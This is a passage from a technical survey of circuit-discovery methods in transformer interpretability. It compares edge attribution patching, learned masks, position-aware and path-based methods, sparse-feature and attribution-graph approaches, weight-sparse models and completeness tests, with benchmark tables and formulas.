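| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 49 minutes |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 26 minutes |

The hybrid takes 46% less time and finds a circuit of nearly the same quality. It kept all four S-Inhibition Heads, while EAP alone missed some of them in small circuits. These heads have low individual scores, so EAP keeps them only when the cutoff is loose.

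The first stage can permanently discard an edge, such as an OR edge with a score of zero, as it can when ACDC follows EAP. The experiment covered one task in one model, and the developers had not yet tuned the cutoff.

### Learning what circuits look like

All the methods so far start from scratch for each model and task. Tan and colleagues instead trained one graph neural network to recognise circuit edges across many models. A graph neural network updates its description of each item using the descriptions of the items connected to it. In their best version, the items are the edges of a transformer's computational graph, so information about one edge can affect the score of another edge that feeds the same node or follows it.

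Their reason for this design is the interaction term described earlier, but the experiment tests the importance of such interactions only indirectly.

Training the network requires models whose correct circuits are already known. Tan and colleagues used small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, and added eight more. They developed the network on 25 model-task pairs and tested it on 16 others. Its median area under the ROC curve was 0.946. When they removed all connections between edges, so that the network had to score each edge separately, the median fell to 0.926.

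That drop of 0.020 measures the benefit of using information from other edges to judge each one. It is small compared with the variation between cases, half of which scored between 0.841 and 0.980. Tan and colleagues note that interactions between edges may not be the only reason for the drop. They also tried 46 configurations before selecting this one by cross-validation.

A second method in the paper did just as well, with a median of 0.950. It adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, and also learns a mask. A small network takes features of the transformer's weights as input, outputs a mask value for each edge, and is trained to preserve the transformer's output. This method needs no known circuits, but the network must be trained from scratch for each case. Both methods were competitive with ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Subnetwork Probing on the same 16 cases. These results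 don't yet show whether a network trained on small constructed models could find circuits in an ordinary language model.

### A like-for-like benchmark

The studies above each used their own prompts, baselines and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same tests. Its circuit track covers GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

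The benchmark judges a method across many circuit sizes instead of one. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, rescaled as before so that 1 matches the full model. The two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better, even when the circuit outdoes the model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate both from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

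The benchmark's learned-mask method is UGS. The table shows CMD for the cases where UGS could run, and the area under the ROC curve for a model with a known IOI circuit.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
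| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The last version of EAP-IG blends the internal signals of each layer instead of the input, which takes more passes. UGS ties with the gradient methods on IOI in GPT-2, is close to the best of them on IOI in Qwen, and does much worse on multiple choice. UGS trains a separate number for every edge, and the 110 training prompts for multiple choice may be too few for that. UGS needed too much memory to run on Gemma and Llama, where EAP-IG with blended inputs scored between 0.00 and 0.22.

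Exact patching was the best method only on GPT-2, even though it should be the ideal form of one-edge testing. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons: it was so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and the effect of patching each edge separately may not predict the effect of patching many together. They add that UGS does consider many edges together and still was not the best method.

### Why the benchmark and the earlier studies disagree

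Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. CMD weights every circuit size from 0 to 100% of the edges equally, so circuits with more than 5% of the edges get 95% of the weight. A method whose circuits are useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than almost every score in the table. Edge Pruning's advantage over ACDC on IOI was 1.2% of the edges against 3.2%, and a difference like that barely changes CMD.

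The baselines also differ. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their masks with ACDC and plain EAP, as did Li and Janson. The benchmark includes EAP-IG, which beats plain EAP on IOI in Qwen by 0.13. The learned mask in the benchmark is UGS rather than Edge Pruning, so the results don't directly show how Edge Pruning would have scored.

The results are therefore compatible. Learned masks find smaller circuits than ACDC at the same faithfulness on IOI, and good gradient rankings do as well as a learned mask when the score covers circuits of all sizes. The benchmark does not include ACDC, which would need a separate run with a different threshold for each circuit size.

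Optimal ablation, which uses learned constants, also did poorly in this setting. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP scored 0.30 with learned constants and 0.03 with corrupted signals, where lower is better. But the benchmark patches all the missing edges with corrupted signals when it tests a circuit, which favours circuits found the same way. Mueller and colleagues also lacked the compute to train the constants together with the circuit, as Li and Janson had done, so they trained them separately.

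### The 2025 shared task

Three teams submitted eight methods to a public competition on the benchmark. One team tried to improve EAP-IG with a learned mask. In the first of two papers titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG scores as starting values for Edge Pruning, averaged the scores of three EAP variants, and finally averaged all four methods. They report these means over IOI in GPT-2, IOI in Qwen and multiple choice in Qwen, on test prompts that the teams could not see:

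| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Training a mask after EAP-IG raised CPR but did not bring the circuits closer to the model. Nearly all of the increase came from GPT-2, where CPR went from 1.89 to 2.37. A CPR of 2.37 means that the circuits' scaled logit difference averaged more than twice the full model's. Such circuits are useful for finding the edges that promote the right answer, but they misrepresent how the model behaves.

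The other paper, by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how the program selects edges. The usual greedy search adds one edge at a time. They instead used integer linear programming, which finds the set of at most $k$ edges with the highest total score, subject to rules about connections:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_e a(e)\,x_e \qquad \text{with } \sum_e x_e \le k, \quad x_e \in \{0,1\}$$

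Here $a(e)$ is the score of edge $e$, and $x_e$ is 1 if the circuit includes it. This method considers the whole set of edges at once, but it scores the set by adding up its single-edge scores. In early experiments, it found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that attribution scores differ from the true importance of edges. Even if every score were exact, interactions between edges would also let total scores rise without making circuits much more faithful. Judging edges together seems to help only if the method measures their joint effect.

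They also found that the scores of 6.5–9.1% of edges changed sign between random samples of the training prompts. Ranking by absolute score could also select too many edges that oppose the answer, so they reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores. Together with integer programming, this improved CMD in four of six cases, by at most 0.003, and worsened it in the other two.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues found no clear winner in the competition because the best method depended on the metric (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). They praised averaging several methods and removing unstable edges, but did not compare how much computation each entry used. Researchers are still testing gradient methods on the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses it to test RelP as a replacement for integrated gradients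 on both nodes and edges.

### Settings and local optima

Learned masks have more settings to tune than one-edge methods. EAP users choose a metric and a number of edges. Mondorf and colleagues searched over ten settings for Edge Pruning, including four learning rates, and chose a different combination for each of their three cases. Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty setting the penalty for one of the compiled models, because it was easily too weak or too strong. They solved this by training for 6,000 steps to find a circuit of 15 edges.

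Training can also settle on a mask that no small change improves, although a better one exists. Li and Janson warn that this happens when a method trains the mask values directly, because they can get stuck between 0 and 1. In the OR gate, for example, if both values start at 1 and training has no randomness, the penalty lowers them equally until each is 0.5. Their sum is then 1, which is just enough to switch on the gate, and lowering either value further would increase the error more than it reduces the penalty. Rounding treats equal values alike, so it either keeps both edges or removes both, which makes the gate fail.

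Random sampling breaks such ties, but it can cause training to get stuck in other ways. For example, the mask might keep or drop the edges that add and subtract 1 independently of each other. If both edges are kept with probability close to 1 and one probability falls slightly, the program will sometimes drop one edge without the other, which changes the output. Training therefore pushes the probability back up and keeps both edges, as ACDC does. With continuous values, training could shrink both edges together. UGS combines the two approaches. It usually sets an edge fully on or off, but draws fractional values more often for edges whose membership in the circuit is uncertain.

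## Does choosing different nodes and edges remove the limit?

The searches described so far mostly use attention heads and MLPs as nodes, but researchers can divide a model in other ways. For example, the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 carries a separate vector at every token position, and each vector mixes several kinds of information. A finer graph can split this edge by position or by kind of information.

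If a coarse edge $e$ has parts $p_1, \dots, p_m$, patching $e$ patches all of them at once, so

$$E(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} E(p_i) + I(\{p_1, \dots, p_m\})$$

Patching a coarse edge tests its parts together, so it includes interactions that separate tests miss. Coarse edges therefore help with redundancy. For example, merging the two inputs of an OR gate into one edge lets a single patch switch the gate off. Fine edges help with cancellation, because a coarse edge whose parts contribute +1 and −1 has no net effect.

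Finer edges also have smaller effects. If an edge has an effect of 0.30 logits, spread evenly over 15 token positions, the edge at each position has an effect of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05 on the logit difference, ACDC would keep the whole edge but remove all 15 of the finer ones.

### Splitting edges by token position

EAP usually adds up an edge's scores over all token positions before ranking it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this distorts the ranking. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, and an edge with one large score can rank below an edge with small scores at many positions.

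To see how often scores cancel, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on IOI twice, taking absolute values after adding the scores over positions in one ranking and before adding them in the other. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different samples of prompts. Cancellation therefore changes the ranking, but this test doesn't show which ranking gives better circuits.

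Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every head and MLP a separate node at each token position. Since only attention moves information between positions, PEAP also needs edges that cross from one position to another. To score such an edge, it replaces one key, value or query vector, recomputes the head's output exactly, and uses a gradient for the rest of the model:

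$$s = (z_h^* - z_h)^\top \, \nabla_{z_h} M$$

Here $z_h$ is the clean output of head $h$ at the receiving position, $z_h^*$ is its output after the replacement, and $M$ is the metric. As in AtP\*, recomputing the softmax avoids errors from saturated attention weights.

The resulting graphs are much larger. For IOI prompts, GPT-2 Small's graph has about 593,000 edges on average, roughly 18 times as many as the graph without positions, and Llama-3-8B's has about 25.7 million.

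#### Prompts of different lengths

Position 5 can hold a name in one prompt and a verb in another, so averaging scores by position number only makes sense if all the prompts follow the same template. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and call the list of spans a schema. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span, even though one is longer. The method then works as follows:

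1. Score every edge between token positions in each prompt.
2. Add up the scores of all edges that join the same components in the same two spans.
3. Average these totals over the prompts and build a circuit of edges between spans.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, replace each of its edges with all the matching edges between tokens.

Scores can still cancel within a span, so the choice of spans matters. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of the schemas. For Greater-Than, it put all four digits of the start year into one span, and small circuits built with this schema were less faithful than those built with a human-made one. When its input also showed which tokens most influenced GPT-2's answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did, and the difference in faithfulness disappeared.

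All prompts must have their spans in the same order. In IOI, either the repeated name or the other name can come first, so the researchers split the prompts into two datasets.

#### Smaller circuits, but new interactions

On Greater-Than, PEAP's circuits were as faithful as ordinary EAP circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI in both models and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness by how often the circuit and the full model predicted the same token on 500 prompts they had not used in the search.

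Some of this gain comes from the method of counting edges. An edge in an ordinary circuit operates at every position, so it appears to be counted once per position. If the edge matters at only one of 12 positions, PEAP can leave out the other 11. That helps anyone trying to describe the mechanism, but it doesn't show that PEAP detects interactions.

Splitting by position can even create interactions between edges. Suppose a head attends to a name that appears twice in a prompt, with a query–key score of 6 at each occurrence and 0 at one other token. The two occurrences together receive 99.9% of the attention. Corrupting the key at one occurrence lowers its score to −6, but the total stays at 99.8% because attention shifts to the other occurrence. Corrupting both keys lowers the total to 0.5%. A graph without positions patches both keys together, so it measures the whole effect. The finer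 graph splits this one important edge into two redundant ones. Because PEAP recomputes the softmax exactly, it would give each a score near zero, which is the correct effect of patching that edge alone.

### Patching a whole path

Testing the edge from one MLP to another changes everything downstream of the second MLP, so the result combines the effects of many routes to the output. Isolating Path Effects (*IPE*; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests complete paths from the input to the output. It changes the signal along one path and leaves all the other signals as they were.

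For a path from $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the output, let $f_a$ be the computation at node $a$ and $x_a$ its clean input. If $x'_a$ is the corrupted input, the changes along the path are

$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a)$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$
$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

IPE adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and computes the new logits. It uses no gradients. Another version removes the first signal instead of replacing it with a corrupted one.

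The earlier example with a primary head P and a backup head B shows what this adds. Patching the edge from the input to P has no effect, because B takes over. Testing paths separates the two consequences:

| Path | Effect when noised |
|---|---|
| input → P → output | −1 |
| input → P → B → output | +1 |
| input → B → output | 0 |

The first path now has its full effect, and the second reveals the backup. This test can detect B's connection to the output, which no single-edge test detects.

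Paths can still interact because they can meet at a node. The three effects add up to zero, but corrupting all three paths lowers the output by 1. B switches on only if P's signal disappears while the input's signal to B is still present. With an OR gate, patching either input's path alone would also still have no effect.

#### Too many paths to test

GPT-2 Small has far more paths than edges. In each layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ (about 95 quadrillion) paths in total, without counting token positions or separate queries, keys and values.

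IPE avoids most of them by starting at the output and building paths backwards. It extends a partial path only if that part's effect exceeds a threshold, which assumes that extending a path never increases its effect. The assumption fails for B. The search first tests B's signal to the output, finds no effect and stops extending that path, so it never tests the longer path that would have revealed B as a backup.

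On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. They also entered IPE in the MIB benchmark, with these results for circuit–model distance (CMD), where lower is better:

| Version of IPE | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path removed | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Path corrupted | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

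With corrupted signals, IPE ties exact edge patching for the best score on GPT-2. On Qwen, it is much worse than EAP-IG with blended activations, which scored 0.01 on IOI and 0.05 on multiple choice, and not much better than random edges, which scored 0.72 and 0.73. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges in Qwen, which has more layers and so more possible paths. They suggest lowering the threshold, which would take more computation.

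The benchmark also accepts only edge scores, so IPE had to score each edge by adding up the scores of all the paths that used it. This loses track of which edges work together. The results therefore don't show how well a circuit made of complete paths would perform.

### Learned features as nodes

Heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated behaviours. One explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to separate such features. It writes an internal signal $x$ as a sum of learned directions $v_i$, of which only a few are active at a time:

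$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The number $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part that the SAE fails to reproduce.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from these features in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and treated each feature and each error term as a node. Their method scores every node with integrated gradients, keeps those above a threshold, and then scores the connections between them. For an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$ in neighbouring components, the connection's score is

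$$\nabla_d m \;\, \nabla_u d \;\, (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

where $m$ is the metric. The formula multiplies the change in $u$ by its effect on $d$, and then by $d$'s effect on the output. For nodes further apart, the method subtracts the part of the effect that travels through nodes in between.

#### What the feature circuits contain

On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The comparison starts at layer 2 because features in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words that may be missing from the test prompts.

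Error terms account for some of this advantage. They contained 1–15% of the variance in the signals. Each one is a whole vector that can carry many kinds of information, so Marks and colleagues warn against comparing it with a single neuron. When they removed the residual stream's error terms, performance dropped severely.

A circuit small enough for a person to read explained much less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left. The remaining circuit used an understandable algorithm, detecting whether the subject is singular or plural and carrying this information past the clause, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

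In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach for needing thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain behaviour.

Marks and colleagues provide better evidence that these searches can find most of what a model uses for a task. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the training data gave it no way to distinguish gender from profession. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession, and removed all 55 together. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. If the search had missed a strong backup for gender, that share should have stayed well above the 50% chance level.

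Using features as nodes still does not make one-edge scores additive. Two features can be redundant, and an SAE can add to the problem by splitting one of the network's features into several, a failure that Shi and colleagues discuss in their survey. Each of the resulting features may then have too small an effect to pass a threshold.

#### Testing features together in Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, compares thresholded integrated gradients with a learned mask over features. It uses only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream, and no error terms. The tasks are IOI, subject–verb agreement and predicting the output of short Python programs.

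The mask found more faithful circuits with fewer features on every task, and one circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20. On a task where the model must predict whether looking up a name in a Python dictionary gives an error, integrated gradients recovered less than half of the performance. The report attributes the difference to the mask's ability to account for how features work together. But the mask was also trained to match the model's logit difference, the same measure used to score the circuits, which gave it an advantage.

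The smaller circuits were not more complete. Removing either method's circuit from the full model brought performance close to zero, and removing the integrated gradients circuit sometimes brought it slightly closer. This fits the earlier result that masks drop redundant parts.

A poor SAE leaves more information in its error term, so a circuit that includes the term can look small and faithful while explaining little. Leaving out the error terms avoids this problem. Placing the SAEs far apart hides everything that happens between them. The circuits in Gemma list the necessary features at four points in the model, but have no edges to show how the features at one point produce those at the next.

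#### A negative result in GPT-2 Small

A replication of the feature-circuit method in GPT-2 Small tried to explain the model's predictions on five short prompts, such as "Make America Great". The strongest feature near the output matched the prediction for only two of them, the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and the word "question" in the line from *Hamlet*. The features that fed into these two were mostly impossible to interpret. The sample was small, and the replicators tested whether a person could follow the circuit, not whether it was faithful or complete. They concluded that features learned separately at each point in the model are too local to form a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers may be necessary.

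### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features of that kind. It replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

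This replacement model still contains two other sources of non-linearity between features: the softmax in attention and the rescaling in normalisation layers. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values they had on the original prompt. A head then takes a fixed weighted average of earlier positions, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. Both operations are linear, so the input to feature $t$ is

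$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, a token embedding or an error term, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. If $a_s$ changes to $a'_s$ and the other activations stay the same, $h_t$ changes by exactly $(a'_s - a_s)\,w_{s \to t}$. The gradient is the same everywhere, so a linear estimate has no error. If two sources change together, their effects on $h_t$ add up, so the interaction is zero.

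#### Where the interactions go

The graph is exact only for the input to a feature, $h_t$. The feature then passes $h_t$ through a non-linear function such as ReLU, so interactions between sources reappear in its output. For an AND gate, $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, each active source adds 1 to the input, but removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0.

An OR gate can disappear from the graph. The gate used earlier, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, needs a feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. On the clean prompt, $x$ and $y$ are both 1, so this feature is inactive. *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making attribution graphs, computes effects only for active features, so the graph would contain no route from $x$ or $y$ to the output and would attribute the output to the constant 1. A backup that is inactive on the clean prompt would be missing for the same reason.

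Freezing attention also removes every effect that works by changing where a head attends, such as the S-Inhibition Heads' influence on the Name Movers in IOI. The graph could show a name moving to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to that name.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this missing part by explaining attention in terms of pairs of features. Before the softmax, with normalisation held fixed, a head's score for an earlier position contains a sum of the form

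$$\sum_{i,j} q_i\,k_j\,W_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the activation of a feature at the current position, $k_j$ is the activation of one at the earlier position, and $W_{ij}$ is a fixed weight. Each term needs both features, so it works like an AND gate. Scoring the pair makes this interaction visible, at the price of many more units to consider. Gao and colleagues see progress in this method, but say that it rarely gives simple attention circuits, because the computation is spread over many heads.

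The replacement model is also only an approximation of the original. Error terms make up the difference on the prompt that produced the graph, but they do not explain it. Scores that are exact for the replacement model can still be wrong for the original, especially after an intervention large enough to change an attention pattern, so researchers need to check important claims by intervening in the original model.

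### Models trained to have few connections

All the approaches above divide an existing model into new units. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead train transformers from the start with most of their weights set to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they keep.

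Their nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where these read from or write to the residual stream. Each nonzero weight is an edge. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they trained a mask on the nodes to look for the smallest circuit that performed well enough, replacing each deleted node's activation with its average.

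Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. These components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so there are few other connections to check, even without considering the task.

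Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict an unexpected failure. To decide whether to end a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole context, so a long list should dilute the signal. When they made a nested list long enough, the full model closed it with too few brackets, as did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse weights make interactions rarer, because fewer signals meet at each node. A node with 100 incoming edges has 4,950 pairs of edges that could interact, while a node with three edges has three pairs. But interactions are still possible, because the model still has non-linear functions. In the bracket circuit, a softmax acts as a threshold that separates nested lists from flat ones, so small changes on several edges could have little effect separately and a large effect together.

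Some redundancy also remains, and in a few cases Gao and colleagues removed apparently redundant nodes by hand and strengthened others to compensate. Their mask favours small circuits, so it can also drop one of two redundant nodes. To check that the circuits were necessary, they deleted a circuit's nodes from the full model, which severely reduced performance. This is evidence against a complete second mechanism for these tasks, though a circuit could pass the test and still leave out a partial backup.

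*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) divides models into single weights, the smallest possible units. Many of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining weights one by one does not show which ones work together on a task.

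These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems. To study existing models, they are developing "bridges", which translate between the internal signals of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. This shows that the two models share a usable signal at that point, but not whether the dense model computes it through an equally small set of connections.

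## How can one tell that a circuit is too small?

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of a mechanism. For example, in a hypothetical model, the input feeds a node S, which feeds two nodes, A and B, and either one is enough to switch on the output. A search that returns only the route through A gives a faithful circuit that omits B.

| What is left running | Output |
|---|---|
| Full model | 1 |
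| The circuit (input → S → A → output) | 1 |
| Full model without the circuit's edges | 0 |
| Circuit without A | 0 |
| Full model without A | 1 |

The first two rows match, so the circuit is perfectly faithful even though it lacks B. The third row doesn't show the gap either, because cutting the edge into S also disables B. Only the last two rows, which remove the same node from the circuit and from the model, show that the model has another route, so a circuit can pass one test of completeness and fail another.

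### Removing the circuit

The simplest test is to remove the circuit's edges from the model and run what remains, which is called the circuit's complement. If the complement can still do the task, the circuit leaves out a route that is enough on its own. On a task with two possible answers, a complement that can no longer do the task should score about 50%, by chance, rather than 0%.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, built this test into the search. Their algorithm, DiscoGP, learns one mask over edges, as Edge Pruning does, and another over the model's individual weights. It sets everything outside the circuit to zero, and its training loss has three terms:

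$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, and the last rewards it for being small. The middle term depends on the complement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log \tilde{p}(y_k \mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde{p}(y_k \mid x_i)$ is the complement's probability for answer $y_k$ on prompt $x_i$, and $K$ is the number of possible answers. The term is lowest when the complement gives every answer the same probability. With two answers, the term is 0.69 per prompt for an even split and 1.20 for a 90–10 split.

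Yu and colleagues' results for ACDC give little support to the claim in their abstract that the model still performs adequately after they remove circuits found by earlier methods. Without ACDC's circuits, GPT-2 Small scored 54.6% on matching pronouns to their antecedents and 50.6% on IOI, both close to chance. It scored 5.0% on factual questions with many possible answers, compared with 0.3% after they removed DiscoGP's circuits. Only the factual questions suggest that ACDC missed a noticeable part of the behaviour, and that part was small.

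The later version of the work, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, covers more methods and tasks. These are some of its accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Pronoun number: circuit | Pronoun number: complement | IOI: circuit | IOI: complement | Facts: circuit | Facts: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 81.0 | 67.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
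| EAP | 95.3 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Edge Pruning | 87.9 | 39.3 | 100 | 49.9 | 90.4 | 0.7 |
| DiscoGP | 99.7 | 39.2 | 100 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 0.6 |

The complement of an ACDC or EAP circuit, meaning the rest of the model, scored at most 67.0% on any of the eight tasks, and the next highest score was 56.3%. So the model could rarely do the task without the circuit.

The larger problem was that many of the circuits could not do the task either. ACDC's IOI circuit and its complement both scored about 50%, so neither was enough on its own. The same thing happens when a search finds only some of an AND gate's inputs. The circuit seems to be missing something it needs, but the complement test does not detect this because the complement fails too. However, ACDC looks for circuits that work when the other edges carry corrupted signals, and this test set those edges to zero, so that difference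 may explain some of the failure.

### Passing the test with most of another circuit left out

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues extended DiscoGP to look for several different circuits for the same task. After finding one circuit $R$, they search again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The number $\sigma(l_e)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the mask currently favours edge $e$, and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model.

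For IOI, they found two circuits that both picked the correct name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289. They shared only 96, which is 4.1% of their combined edges but about twice the 46 expected for two random sets of those sizes. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 lowered its accuracy to 46.2%, and removing the second lowered it to 45.8%.

Both circuits pass the complement test, yet removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges, or 93%, in place. The 96 removed edges may include steps that both circuits need, like the edge into S in the invented model. Edges outside both circuits may also interfere with the second. In either case, a circuit can pass the test while leaving out nearly all of another circuit that works.

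Training for completeness makes this more likely. DiscoGP's middle term rewards it for finding edges whose removal breaks the model. DiscoGP can break a route without including all of its edges in the circuit, just as removing one input switches off an AND gate.

### Removing the same parts from circuit and model

Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion can detect the missing route in the invented model because it compares the circuit and the model under the same damage. In practice, the test works as follows:

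1. Draw a random subset $K$ of the circuit's nodes.
2. Run the circuit without $K$, with everything outside the circuit still patched.
3. Run the full model with only $K$ patched.
4. Record the difference in the metric between the two runs.
5. Repeat for many subsets, and look at the largest difference as well as the average.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, testing random subsets was enough to find the gaps in the smaller baseline circuit, but finding those in the fuller circuit required a greedy search. Yu and colleagues consider random sampling unreliable for this and prefer the complement test, which needs only one extra run per prompt.

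Random subsets can miss a gap. Suppose a model has 11 interchangeable heads, any one of which suffices, and the circuit contains ten of them. The circuit keeps working until all ten are removed, so only a subset that contains all ten reveals that the eleventh is missing. If each head has an even chance of being in $K$, this happens on average once in 1,024 draws, and it takes about 3,070 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A researcher who suspects the ten heads do the same job can remove them together and find the gap in one test.

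The same approach works for edges. Chen and colleagues removed the three edges of their IOI circuit from the full GPT-2 model, separately and together, by setting them to zero. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
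| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any one of the three edges lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowers it by more than 68. This interaction is much larger than those in the IOI experiments on backup heads. It is also hard to explain, because the edges form a chain, and cutting a chain in two places should do little more damage than cutting it once unless the edges also support other routes. The final accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model must be systematically biased toward the wrong name. The result needs to be replicated before it can be treated as typical.

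### Statistical tests and random circuits

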